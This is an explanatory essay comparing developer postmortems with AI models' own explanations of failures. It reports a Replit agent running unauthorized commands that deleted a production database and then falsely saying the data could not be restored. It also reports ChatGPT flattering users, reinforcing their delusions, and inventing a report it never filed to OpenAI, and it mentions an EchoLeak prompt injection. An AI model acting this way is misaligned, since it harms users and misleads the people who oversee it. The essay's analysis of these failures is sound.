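# Developer postmortems compared with models' own accounts of the same failures

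## What developers and models can each know about a failure

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database from entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's project and then wrote that the data could not be restored. But Lemkin recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported.

Failures like this one tend to produce two explanations. The developer may publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Users often also ask the model why it failed, and its answer, usually available within seconds, is the model's own account. Engineers writing a postmortem can draw on logs, deployment records and experiments, and may spend weeks on them, while a model answers from what it can read when asked.

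### What a model has to go on

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of the text it writes runs as commands. When a user asks an agent "why did you do that?", its answer can draw on the model's weights, its context window, and whatever its tools can fetch.

The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. They hold much general knowledge, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* treats as a side effect of learning to predict text. Training leaves no record of how it adjusted the weights, so a model cannot look up which examples or scores gave it a habit. Developers also finish training a model before they release it, so its weights cannot contain the postmortem of a failure that came afterwards. A later model may have learned about the failure from published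 text, but the failure was its predecessor's.

The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next word, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the results that tools have returned. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", distinct from the text used in training. Many products also keep the model's reasoning there, meaning what it writes before it answers or acts. When a model explains an earlier action, it is therefore largely reading a transcript. It reads the command and whatever came just before, then writes an explanation that fits. Another reader with the same transcript could do much the same. To test whether models have some further access to their own workings, researchers have planted a known cause and asked the model about it.

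A model's fluent description of itself is weak evidence of what it can know about a failure, because a description can be apt without coming from observation. In a chat that Scientific American described, Anthropic's model Claude compared its view of a conversation to a book with all its pages visible at once. That is a fair picture of a context window, but Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told the magazine that the model's representation of itself draws on science-fiction archetypes.

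Tools can greatly expand what a model can know about a failure. An agent can search documentation, open log files or read source code to bring new evidence into its context window before it answers, but only if someone has given it the tools and permission. An ordinary chat product gives the model no access to the developer's internal records.

Confabulation is a fluent explanation produced without access to the real cause and not marked as a guess. The word was in use for language models by 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison applied it to invented facts in general in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. Invented causes are harder to catch, because the reader often has no way to look them up.

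### Four places where a cause can lie

A contributing cause is a condition without which a failure would not have happened or would have been milder. Most failures have several, which can lie in training, the serving system, the harness, or the agent's permissions and environment.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning shapes a model's behaviour. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with reward signals (such as scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer), and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the developer chooses and how it weights them. None of this training process appears in the model's later conversations.

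A small example from 2026 shows how completely such a cause can be hidden. OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins, most often for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places in the context window before the user's messages, which called for playful language. A model could have read and cited that instruction, but it would have missed the larger cause, a reward signal that scored answers with these creatures above otherwise similar answers without them. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* recounts that OpenAI found this signal and that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Its users therefore lacked even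 the partial clue that the Nerdy system prompt had provided.

The **serving system** is the set of servers, routing, compilers and sampling code that runs a trained model for users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the last step of text generation. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code draws one at random from that distribution. Under top-p sampling, the code first ranks the tokens by probability (p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ …) and keeps only the top k, where k is the smallest number for which p₁ + … + p_k reaches a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999).

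Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the next word and "Lyon" 0.01. If a fault removes the top candidate before the word is sampled, as a compiler bug at Anthropic sometimes did in the summer of 2025, the answer may well read "Lyon". That word then joins the context window as part of the model's own answer, and nothing in the text shows that the sampling code was responsible. The model's internal calculations might still register the word as unlikely, but this wouldn't identify the bug, because unlikely words have many causes.

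The harness is the software around a model that builds its context window, runs its tools and keeps its history. Faults in the harness can leave traces that the model can read, but these don't always help it identify the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The model could read the line, but reading it didn't show how it affected the quality of the code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers found the effect by removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

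A second fault in the same product was a bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning from the conversation history. The reasoning normally stays there so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. When it is deleted, the model sees only a shorter history and has little evidence that anything was removed.

An agent learns what it is allowed to do mostly by running commands and seeing whether they succeed or return an error. A successful command shows that the agent had access, but not whether anyone meant it to. The agent has a fuller record of material from its environment, because that material must enter the context window to have an effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. The model had those instructions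 in its context window, but it could not see that the system around it lacked a filter.

| Where the cause lies | Trace in the context window | Records the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None beyond the behaviour itself | Training runs, reward signals and their weighting, test results for each version |
| Serving system | Odd words or errors, with no sign of their origin | Deployment history, routing and server logs, reruns of the same prompt |
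| Harness | System prompt, tool results and surviving reasoning text; usually no sign of deletions | Code changes, release dates, experiments that remove one change at a time |
| Permissions and environment | Commands that worked or failed; text from files, emails and web pages | Access settings, tool logs, documentation of the platform |

The experiments in the right-hand column matter more than the quantity of records. Calling something a contributing cause means claiming that the outcome would have been different without it, and the direct way to test that is to remove the suspected cause and run the system again. A model answering in a single conversation can identify an instruction as a possible cause, but it has no run without that instruction to compare.

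Developers cannot always determine exactly what caused a failure either. OpenAI called its explanation of the 2025 sycophancy failure an "early assessment" and said that several changes "may have played a part". Anthropic wrote that its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine, and that its compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Ezell and colleagues also point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Developers are still better placed than models to explain most causes, though a postmortem gives only one party's account.

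### Three questions inside one "why"

"Why did you do that?" combines three questions: what happened, what immediately led to it, and why the system was disposed or able to do it. Ezell and colleagues divide causes in a similar way. System factors, such as training data or a badly written system prompt, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous task or a malicious web page, trigger the failure. The causes closest to the incident are "cognitive errors", their term for flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term is an analytic label and does not imply a human-like mind. These categories match the three questions only loosely, because Ezell and colleagues class excessive access to tools as a contextual factor, although it affects what the system is able to do.

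They also identify which kinds of evidence bear on which kinds of cause. Reasoning text and the model's recorded actions can provide evidence about every kind. System documentation and change logs provide evidence only about the predisposing factors, and a model in conversation with a user does not normally have these documents.

The Replit agent's account divides in the same way. The agent wrote that it had run commands without authorization, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted data from the production database. The agent also cited empty results from its database queries as the trigger, and a transcript would contain such results. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, written from Lemkin's side, explains that the agent was able to delete live data because development work used the same database, an arrangement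 that had not occurred to the customer either. An agent could see from its own commands that it had reached live data, but the lack of a barrier was a matter of the platform's design, and Replit responded by separating the databases.

A model's correct description of a failure can make its explanation of the cause seem credible, even when no evidence supports that explanation.

### The argument against asking

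Benj Edwards argued against asking chatbots about their mistakes in an August 2025 Ars Technica article that Wired also carried. One reason for this advice is that a chatbot cannot observe its training or the systems around it. Another is that a model responds to a request for an explanation as it does to any other prompt, by producing the sort of text that usually follows, whether or not it has grounds for it.

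AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a message written to ChatGPT as if it had advised a startup, a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. If a model will apologize for advice it never gave, its apology for a real failure is poor evidence that it has identified what went wrong. The post also objects to treating an apology as a sign that the chatbot will behave differently in future. That objection holds even when the apology names the right cause, because a conversation does not ordinarily change the model's weights.

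This limit on access applies to any model that answers only from its weights and a bare conversation. Better reasoning may improve its guesses about reward signals or compilers, and a careful model may label them as guesses, but neither supplies the missing records. The limit is weaker when the context window includes reasoning text from before the action, because the model can then quote a plan it wrote at the time. Ezell and colleagues caution, however, that explicit reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output, so even such a plan is imperfect evidence.

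The argument weakens most when a model can read logs, code or documentation. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs that did not, and the comparison exposed the reward signal. Anthropic used its automated reviewer to re-examine the code changes behind the deleted-reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the necessary repositories. Opus 4.6 did not find it, so having its own sessions disrupted by the bug gave it no visible advantage.

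The models had help in both successful cases. OpenAI's engineers had the training data and a suspicious word to search for, and Anthropic already knew which changes were at fault when it ran the test. Each model worked from records it was given, as an outside investigator would, rather than reporting on itself. Edwards's advice is therefore sound for the usual situation, in which a user types "why?" into a chat window, but too broad if it is taken to cover a model that has the evidence available.

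### Setting the two accounts side by side

A useful comparison starts with the developer's finding, including its hedges. It then gives the model's words, who recorded them, whether they come from a log, a screenshot or a news report, and what question prompted them, because a leading question can suggest the cause that the model then repeats. For some failures, nobody documented any statement by the model, so there is no account to compare with the developer's. A plausible reply from a model today would be evidence about today's model. The comparison ends with where the accounts agree, covering the event, its trigger and its deeper causes separately, and what the model would have needed to see to get the rest right.

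For the Replit agent's claim about restoring data, that last item was short and already public. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that rolling a project back to an earlier checkpoint also reverses "any database changes".

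## The April 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update: causes in training

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In Willison's (2025) favourite example, a Reddit user showed ChatGPT a plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the title of the user's post, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

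Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting quirks in the people who judge a model's answers. OpenAI wrote that, besides praising users, the April version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training, which leaves no record that a model can read later. Its postmortem describes in unusual detail how the company trains and tests an update, so it shows fairly precisely what ChatGPT would have needed to know to explain its own behavior.

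### Release, first fix and model rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

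OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison found this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the postmortem of 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

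OpenAI's postmortem explains why ChatGPT's flattery got worse with the April update, but leaves the earlier flattery largely unexplained. Crouse (2025), in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, reported on 22 April, two days before the rollout began, that users found ChatGPT too eager to please after an update on 27 March. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

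### How a change in weights can favour flattery

By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined those that looked good into a single model, and evaluated that model before launch. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

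One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users may also give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

An invented example shows why the weighting of reward signals matters. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and that training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. A primary signal scores general quality and a thumbs signal predicts whether the user will like the answer. The total is a weighted sum:

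total = (primary weight × primary score) + (thumbs weight × thumbs score)

| Invented answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 and the other signal has 0.8, the candid answer gets the higher total score, and training makes answers like it more likely. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even though the two answers and their separate scores are the same. In this example, the result flips when the thumbs weight passes one third.

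The example also shows how changes can look harmless one at a time. Suppose the primary signal starts with a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal with 0.2, and two adjustments each move 0.1 from the first to the second. Either adjustment alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI similarly wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. It gave no weights or formula, and a real system is likely to be more complicated than a sum of two scores.

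A conversation does not show the model's weights. If a user had pasted both answers into ChatGPT and asked which one it preferred and why, the model could have discussed their tone and content at length, but it could not have told from them that its training had recently started to put more emphasis on users' approval.

### What OpenAI claimed, and how firmly

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and introduced its central claim with "we believe". The claim was that the changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The postmortem therefore does not attribute the weakening to the thumbs data alone, although that data is the only new reward signal it describes.

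Memory, the ChatGPT feature that lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations, is the least certain of the suspected causes. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Unlike the other suspected causes, some of a user's memory can reach the context window, so ChatGPT might have been able to read a remembered fact about the user. Determining whether memory had made its answer more flattering would still have required a comparison with the same conversation without that fact.

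OpenAI did not describe any experiment that retrained the update with one change left out. Its engineers knew which changes they had made and how the new model behaved, and they proposed a mechanism that fits both. Their evidence is much better than what a model has available in a chat, but weaker than a controlled test of each change.

Some press reports dropped OpenAI's hedges. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* stated as fact that memory had strengthened the effect. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, quoted the sentence about the weakened primary signal without the words "we believe". A chatbot that searches the web for the cause of this failure could find these versions first and might then sound more certain than OpenAI was.

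### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally gave good results, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and a model that tells ordinary users what they want to hear does not fit that description well.

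OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, so the tests relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If training on thumbs data had taught the model to win approval in the moment, a test based on thumbs data would probably count that as an improvement. OpenAI concluded that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

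Hands-on testing came closer to catching the problem. Before each launch, experienced model designers talk to the new version in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but a few reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because its metrics were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

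That decision was also a contributing cause, since a delay would have kept the update from most users. The evidence for this is in testers' notes and launch discussions, which ChatGPT could not see. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, allow behavioural problems to block a release even when A/B tests look good, and consider an opt-in trial phase before some launches.

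### The system prompt before and after

The emergency change of Sunday night is a useful contrast, because ChatGPT could read the remedy.

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts at the time, but users can sometimes get a chatbot to print its instructions. Someone posting as @elder_plinius had captured the prompt from before and after the change, and Willison compared the two versions. In the old one, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the new one, it instructed ChatGPT to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

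Willison at first concluded from this comparison that the old line had caused the flattery, and he introduced the old text as the prompt responsible. A day later he wrote that, in the absence of a denial, he had decided to believe that OpenAI had removed the line as part of the fix. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had given this view some support when he posted that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that his colleagues had found an antidote.

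OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. Willison corrected his post and added that other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary workaround while engineers rolled back the model.

An informed outsider who had both prompts therefore chose the wrong cause. ChatGPT would normally have had only one of them in a conversation. If it had cited the old line to explain its flattery that weekend, its answer would have been plausible and based on a real instruction, but wrong. After the change, the model could have inferred that its developer was worried about flattery, but the new prompt contained nothing about the thumbs signal. No reply of either kind is documented, so these points concern only the information available to the model.

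### What ChatGPT wrote about its own flattery

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a user told ChatGPT it had become overly sycophantic. ChatGPT agreed, and added that by pointing this out the user was "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most".

The article attributes its examples to screenshots that users shared on social media. It paraphrases the user's message and omits the date and the rest of the conversation. The user could have told ChatGPT to joke or exaggerate earlier in the conversation. The exchange may also predate the April update, since people were already complaining about flattery before then. The remark is reasonable evidence of how ChatGPT responded to criticism around that time, but it does not establish much about the update itself.

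The model's reply explains very little, because it accepted the user's description of what was happening without giving a trigger or a deeper cause. It then flattered the user for noticing the flattery. The model's agreement is also weak evidence that it had recognised anything, since a sycophantic model would probably agree with this criticism whether or not it was accurate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). He didn't give a cause in that statement, but his staff had the training records and could look for one.

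### Admissions to users with delusions

ChatGPT made longer statements in later conversations, but they concern different failures. Those failures occurred in May 2025 or later, after OpenAI had finished rolling back the model, so the postmortem does not explain them. The statements do show what ChatGPT could produce when someone asked it to account for itself.

The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) describes Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. The model responded that the theory was sound and, when he asked whether he was unwell, that he was not delusional. Hospitals admitted him twice in May for manic episodes. His mother then read the chat log and prompted ChatGPT to "please self-report what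 went wrong".

ChatGPT answered that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". It also wrote that it had given "the illusion of sentient companionship" and should have regularly reminded Irwin that it was a language model without beliefs or feelings. Its final reflection referred to a "higher duty" to protect him, which it had not upheld.

Much of this accurately describes the conversation. The newspaper reviewed Irwin's interactions from 1 May onwards, and the messages it quotes show ChatGPT encouraging him and dismissing his doubts. His mother's prompt did not mention his condition, so ChatGPT was not simply repeating her words when it referred to a manic episode. But she did tell it that something had gone wrong and ask it to report on itself. ChatGPT also had the conversation available, so it could identify messages that a careful reader would find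 alarming too.

ChatGPT's confession did not explain why it had written those messages. Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, gave a partial explanation, saying that conversations like Irwin's are rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. She said the company was training ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress as they appear. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argued that OpenAI and its competitors had known for years that sycophancy was a safety risk but had traded off work on it against releasing new models. Neither explanation is a postmortem, and OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was still working to understand how ChatGPT might reinforce existing behaviour. Both explanations concern matters outside the chat log, which the confession did not address.

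OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) contains a shorter admission. ChatGPT had told a screenwriter named Small that her soulmate would meet her at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 p.m. Nobody came, as had happened once before in Carpinteria. When she wrote that it had done this more than once, ChatGPT replied "I know" and told her she was right. The transcript supports the admission, but her message had supplied the facts ChatGPT agreed with.

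### A report to OpenAI that ChatGPT could not make

Over about three weeks and more than a million words, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics on which the fate of the world depended. It then made a claim that nobody could check by reading the conversation. The New York Times reported his story in 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then studied the full transcript (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

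When Brooks realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT told him that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Futurism quotes his reply, "Prove to me you're self reporting". According to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, ChatGPT then claimed that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered the flag manually. Elsewhere it wrote that the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

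Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT did not have this ability. He told Fortune the messages were so convincing that he began to wonder whether the company had added it since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

ChatGPT was clearly confabulating about the system around it. Using a reporting tool would normally have left a command and a result in the context window, but ChatGPT had no such tool, so it had no basis for claiming to have filed a report. OpenAI does run software that flags problematic conversations, but as Adler pointed out, ChatGPT has no access to it and could not have known whether a flag existed. Its statement about an automatic flag was therefore unfounded, even if there was one.

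Brooks's demand for proof would be reasonable to make of a person, who might respond with a receipt or a case number. ChatGPT could only write more text, and the added detail made the false claim more believable. A check with the company settled the question.

The transcript also led Adler to failures at OpenAI that the model could not have described. He told Fortune that the company had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which could have detected that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their output was disconnected from the rest of the safety process. Brooks had contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly and in detail, and received mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI answered that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. *Man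 vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks later sued the company.

### Goblins, with measurements

In 2026, OpenAI blamed its models' habit of mentioning goblins on the reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality. It had better evidence for this than for its explanation of the sycophancy update, because engineers were looking for particular words and could count them.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. In a later analysis, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The comparison of training outputs that exposed the Nerdy reward also showed that the reward tended to score outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that engineers audited.

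Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, which left the goblins in other conversations unexplained. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without that prompt and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. It wrote that "the evidence suggests" the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also described a loop that could spread such a habit further. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model produces more answers like it, and developers reuse some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from sample answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

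OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so as a temporary remedy OpenAI also instructed the model in the coding agent Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026).

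The model could read the prohibition meant to fix the problem, as it could with the emergency prompt of April 2025. The prohibition was so specific that the model might have guessed it had a habit of mentioning these animals. It could not have learned from the prohibition that a reward for a different personality was involved. OpenAI's text quotes no explanation by the model, so there is no account to compare with the measurements.

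### A model that kept writing an answer it had rejected

Anthropic published the model's words together with the cause for one training failure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes what it calls "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternates between two answers.

In the published example, the model was solving a geometry problem during training. It reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area of a triangle, and correctly derived S = 24, but then wrote 48. It corrected itself, then wrote 48 again. At first it described the error as an accident. After several more attempts it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me", and later that its fingers were possessed. It derived 24 once more, then gave 48 as its final answer.

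Anthropic explained that the label used to assign rewards for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. The company wrote that this "seems to have" created a conflict between an answer the model had internalised and its correct reasoning at the time. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems with incorrect labels.

Researchers also used an attribution graph, which shows which internal features contributed to an output, to trace the answer back to a feature that promoted saying "48". This feature was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. They then applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to part of the problem statement, and it produced the explanation that the standard answer was 48. Both results are consistent with a memorised answer. Together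 with the known labelling error, they make this the best-supported cause of the training failures discussed here, although Anthropic published the internal analysis for only one transcript.

The model described the event accurately. It identified the right and wrong answers and recognised that it kept producing the wrong one against its own calculation. Its explanations, an accident and a demon, did not help find the cause, and the talk of demons may have been only a figure of speech. A model with general knowledge of machine learning could have guessed that it had memorised a bad answer, but the published excerpt contains no such guess. Confirming such a guess would have required the training label.

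Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and did not expect it to be common outside training. It had also observed the behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5, and discussed it again in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.6 gave a different explanation in conversations after the event. Anthropic interviewed three instances of the model before release, at least one of them with a draft of the system card. One instance described answer thrashing as the model's computation being "overridden by something external to its reasoning". Anthropic did not specify what that instance had read. It is clearer what Claude had read in *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven*, a LessWrong review in which the reviewer asked Claude for its view of the system card. Claude replied that the model had computed the correct answer and that "a memorized wrong one" had overridden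 it. This agrees with Anthropic's finding, but the system card Claude was commenting on already contained that finding. Experiments that plant a known cause in training can test whether a model can describe such a habit without first reading about it.

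## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025: causes in the serving system

For several weeks in the late summer of 2025, faults in the serving system made some of Claude's answers worse although, by Anthropic's account, the trained model had not changed. A habit learned in training usually appears wherever the model runs, but these faults affected some requests and not others, so two people using the same model on the same afternoon could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

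Complaints increased mainly from late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025). A Reddit user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and ignored its own plan, and others reported that it had begun to "lie about the changes it made to code". The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Some users suspected Anthropic of throttling the model on purpose. Others thought the company might be running a quantized version, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing. Some people blamed the users, whose conversations and codebases had grown longer and harder to handle.

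### An explanation in instalments

Anthropic's first notice concerned only the Opus models. *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), from the monitoring service IsDown, reproduces it under the date 29 August. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August because of a rollout of its "inference stack", the software that runs a trained model, and that it had reversed the rollout. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, wrote that the problem lasted 56.5 hours. He found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

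On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two faults that had affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Engineers had fixed both and were still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later they added Opus 3 to the list. The postmortem of 17 September described three faults and how they had overlapped.

| Fault | Models and dates | What a conversation could show |
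|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 from 5 August; Anthropic rolled out the fix between 4 and 18 September | Weaker answers, with no distinctive mark |
| High probability for tokens that did not belong | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| Loss of the most probable token | Haiku 3.5 until 4 September; possibly Opus 3 until 12 September, and Sonnet 4 | A less suitable word, with no sign that a better one was missing |

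Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic wants answers of the same quality on every platform, so engineers have to check each change on all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether this flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer experience.

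### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August a routing error sent some short requests to those servers, at first about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads traffic over its machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

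About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share can be much higher than the 0.8% of requests affected because each user sends many messages. In a hypothetical case where each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 messages would have a 33% chance of at least one misrouted message (1 − 0.992⁵⁰).

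The chances were not in fact independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users were therefore affected more than others, and might have had a whole session of poor answers. If a user in such a session asked Claude what was going wrong, the wrong server probably answered that question too. The session would also contain consistently weak work, with no good stretch for the model to compare it with, and this looks much like the result of a hard task or a limit of the model.

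Anthropic did not explain why servers for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg, in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that those servers ran a differently trained model. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's postmortem suggested compression or shortcuts in how such servers handle earlier text. Nothing published shows whether either guess is right.

### Tokens that did not belong

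The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might have seen "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the reply.

Of the three faults, only this one had a conspicuous symptom. The Thai word was in the context window as part of Claude's answer, so Claude could have read it and correctly reported that it did not belong. But nothing in the context window showed the server's role in producing it. A model asked to explain the word could reasonably guess that it came from multilingual training data or was prompted by a foreign name earlier in the conversation.

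The same symptom can also have different causes, which can't be told apart from the stray characters alone. Another commenter in the thread on Anthropic's postmortem reported that DeepSeek's model constantly broke into Chinese or gibberish when he raised its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. In that case, the user had caused the problem himself by changing this setting.

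Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added deployment tests that check Claude's output for unexpected characters, which doesn't require the model to assess itself.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault takes longer to explain, because engineers exposed it while repairing an older one.

Claude models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads each of them over tens of chips or more. The probabilities a model calculates for each possible next token are therefore on different chips, and the sampling code has to coordinate between chips to sort them. In December 2024 engineers found that on TPUs this code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround for that case.

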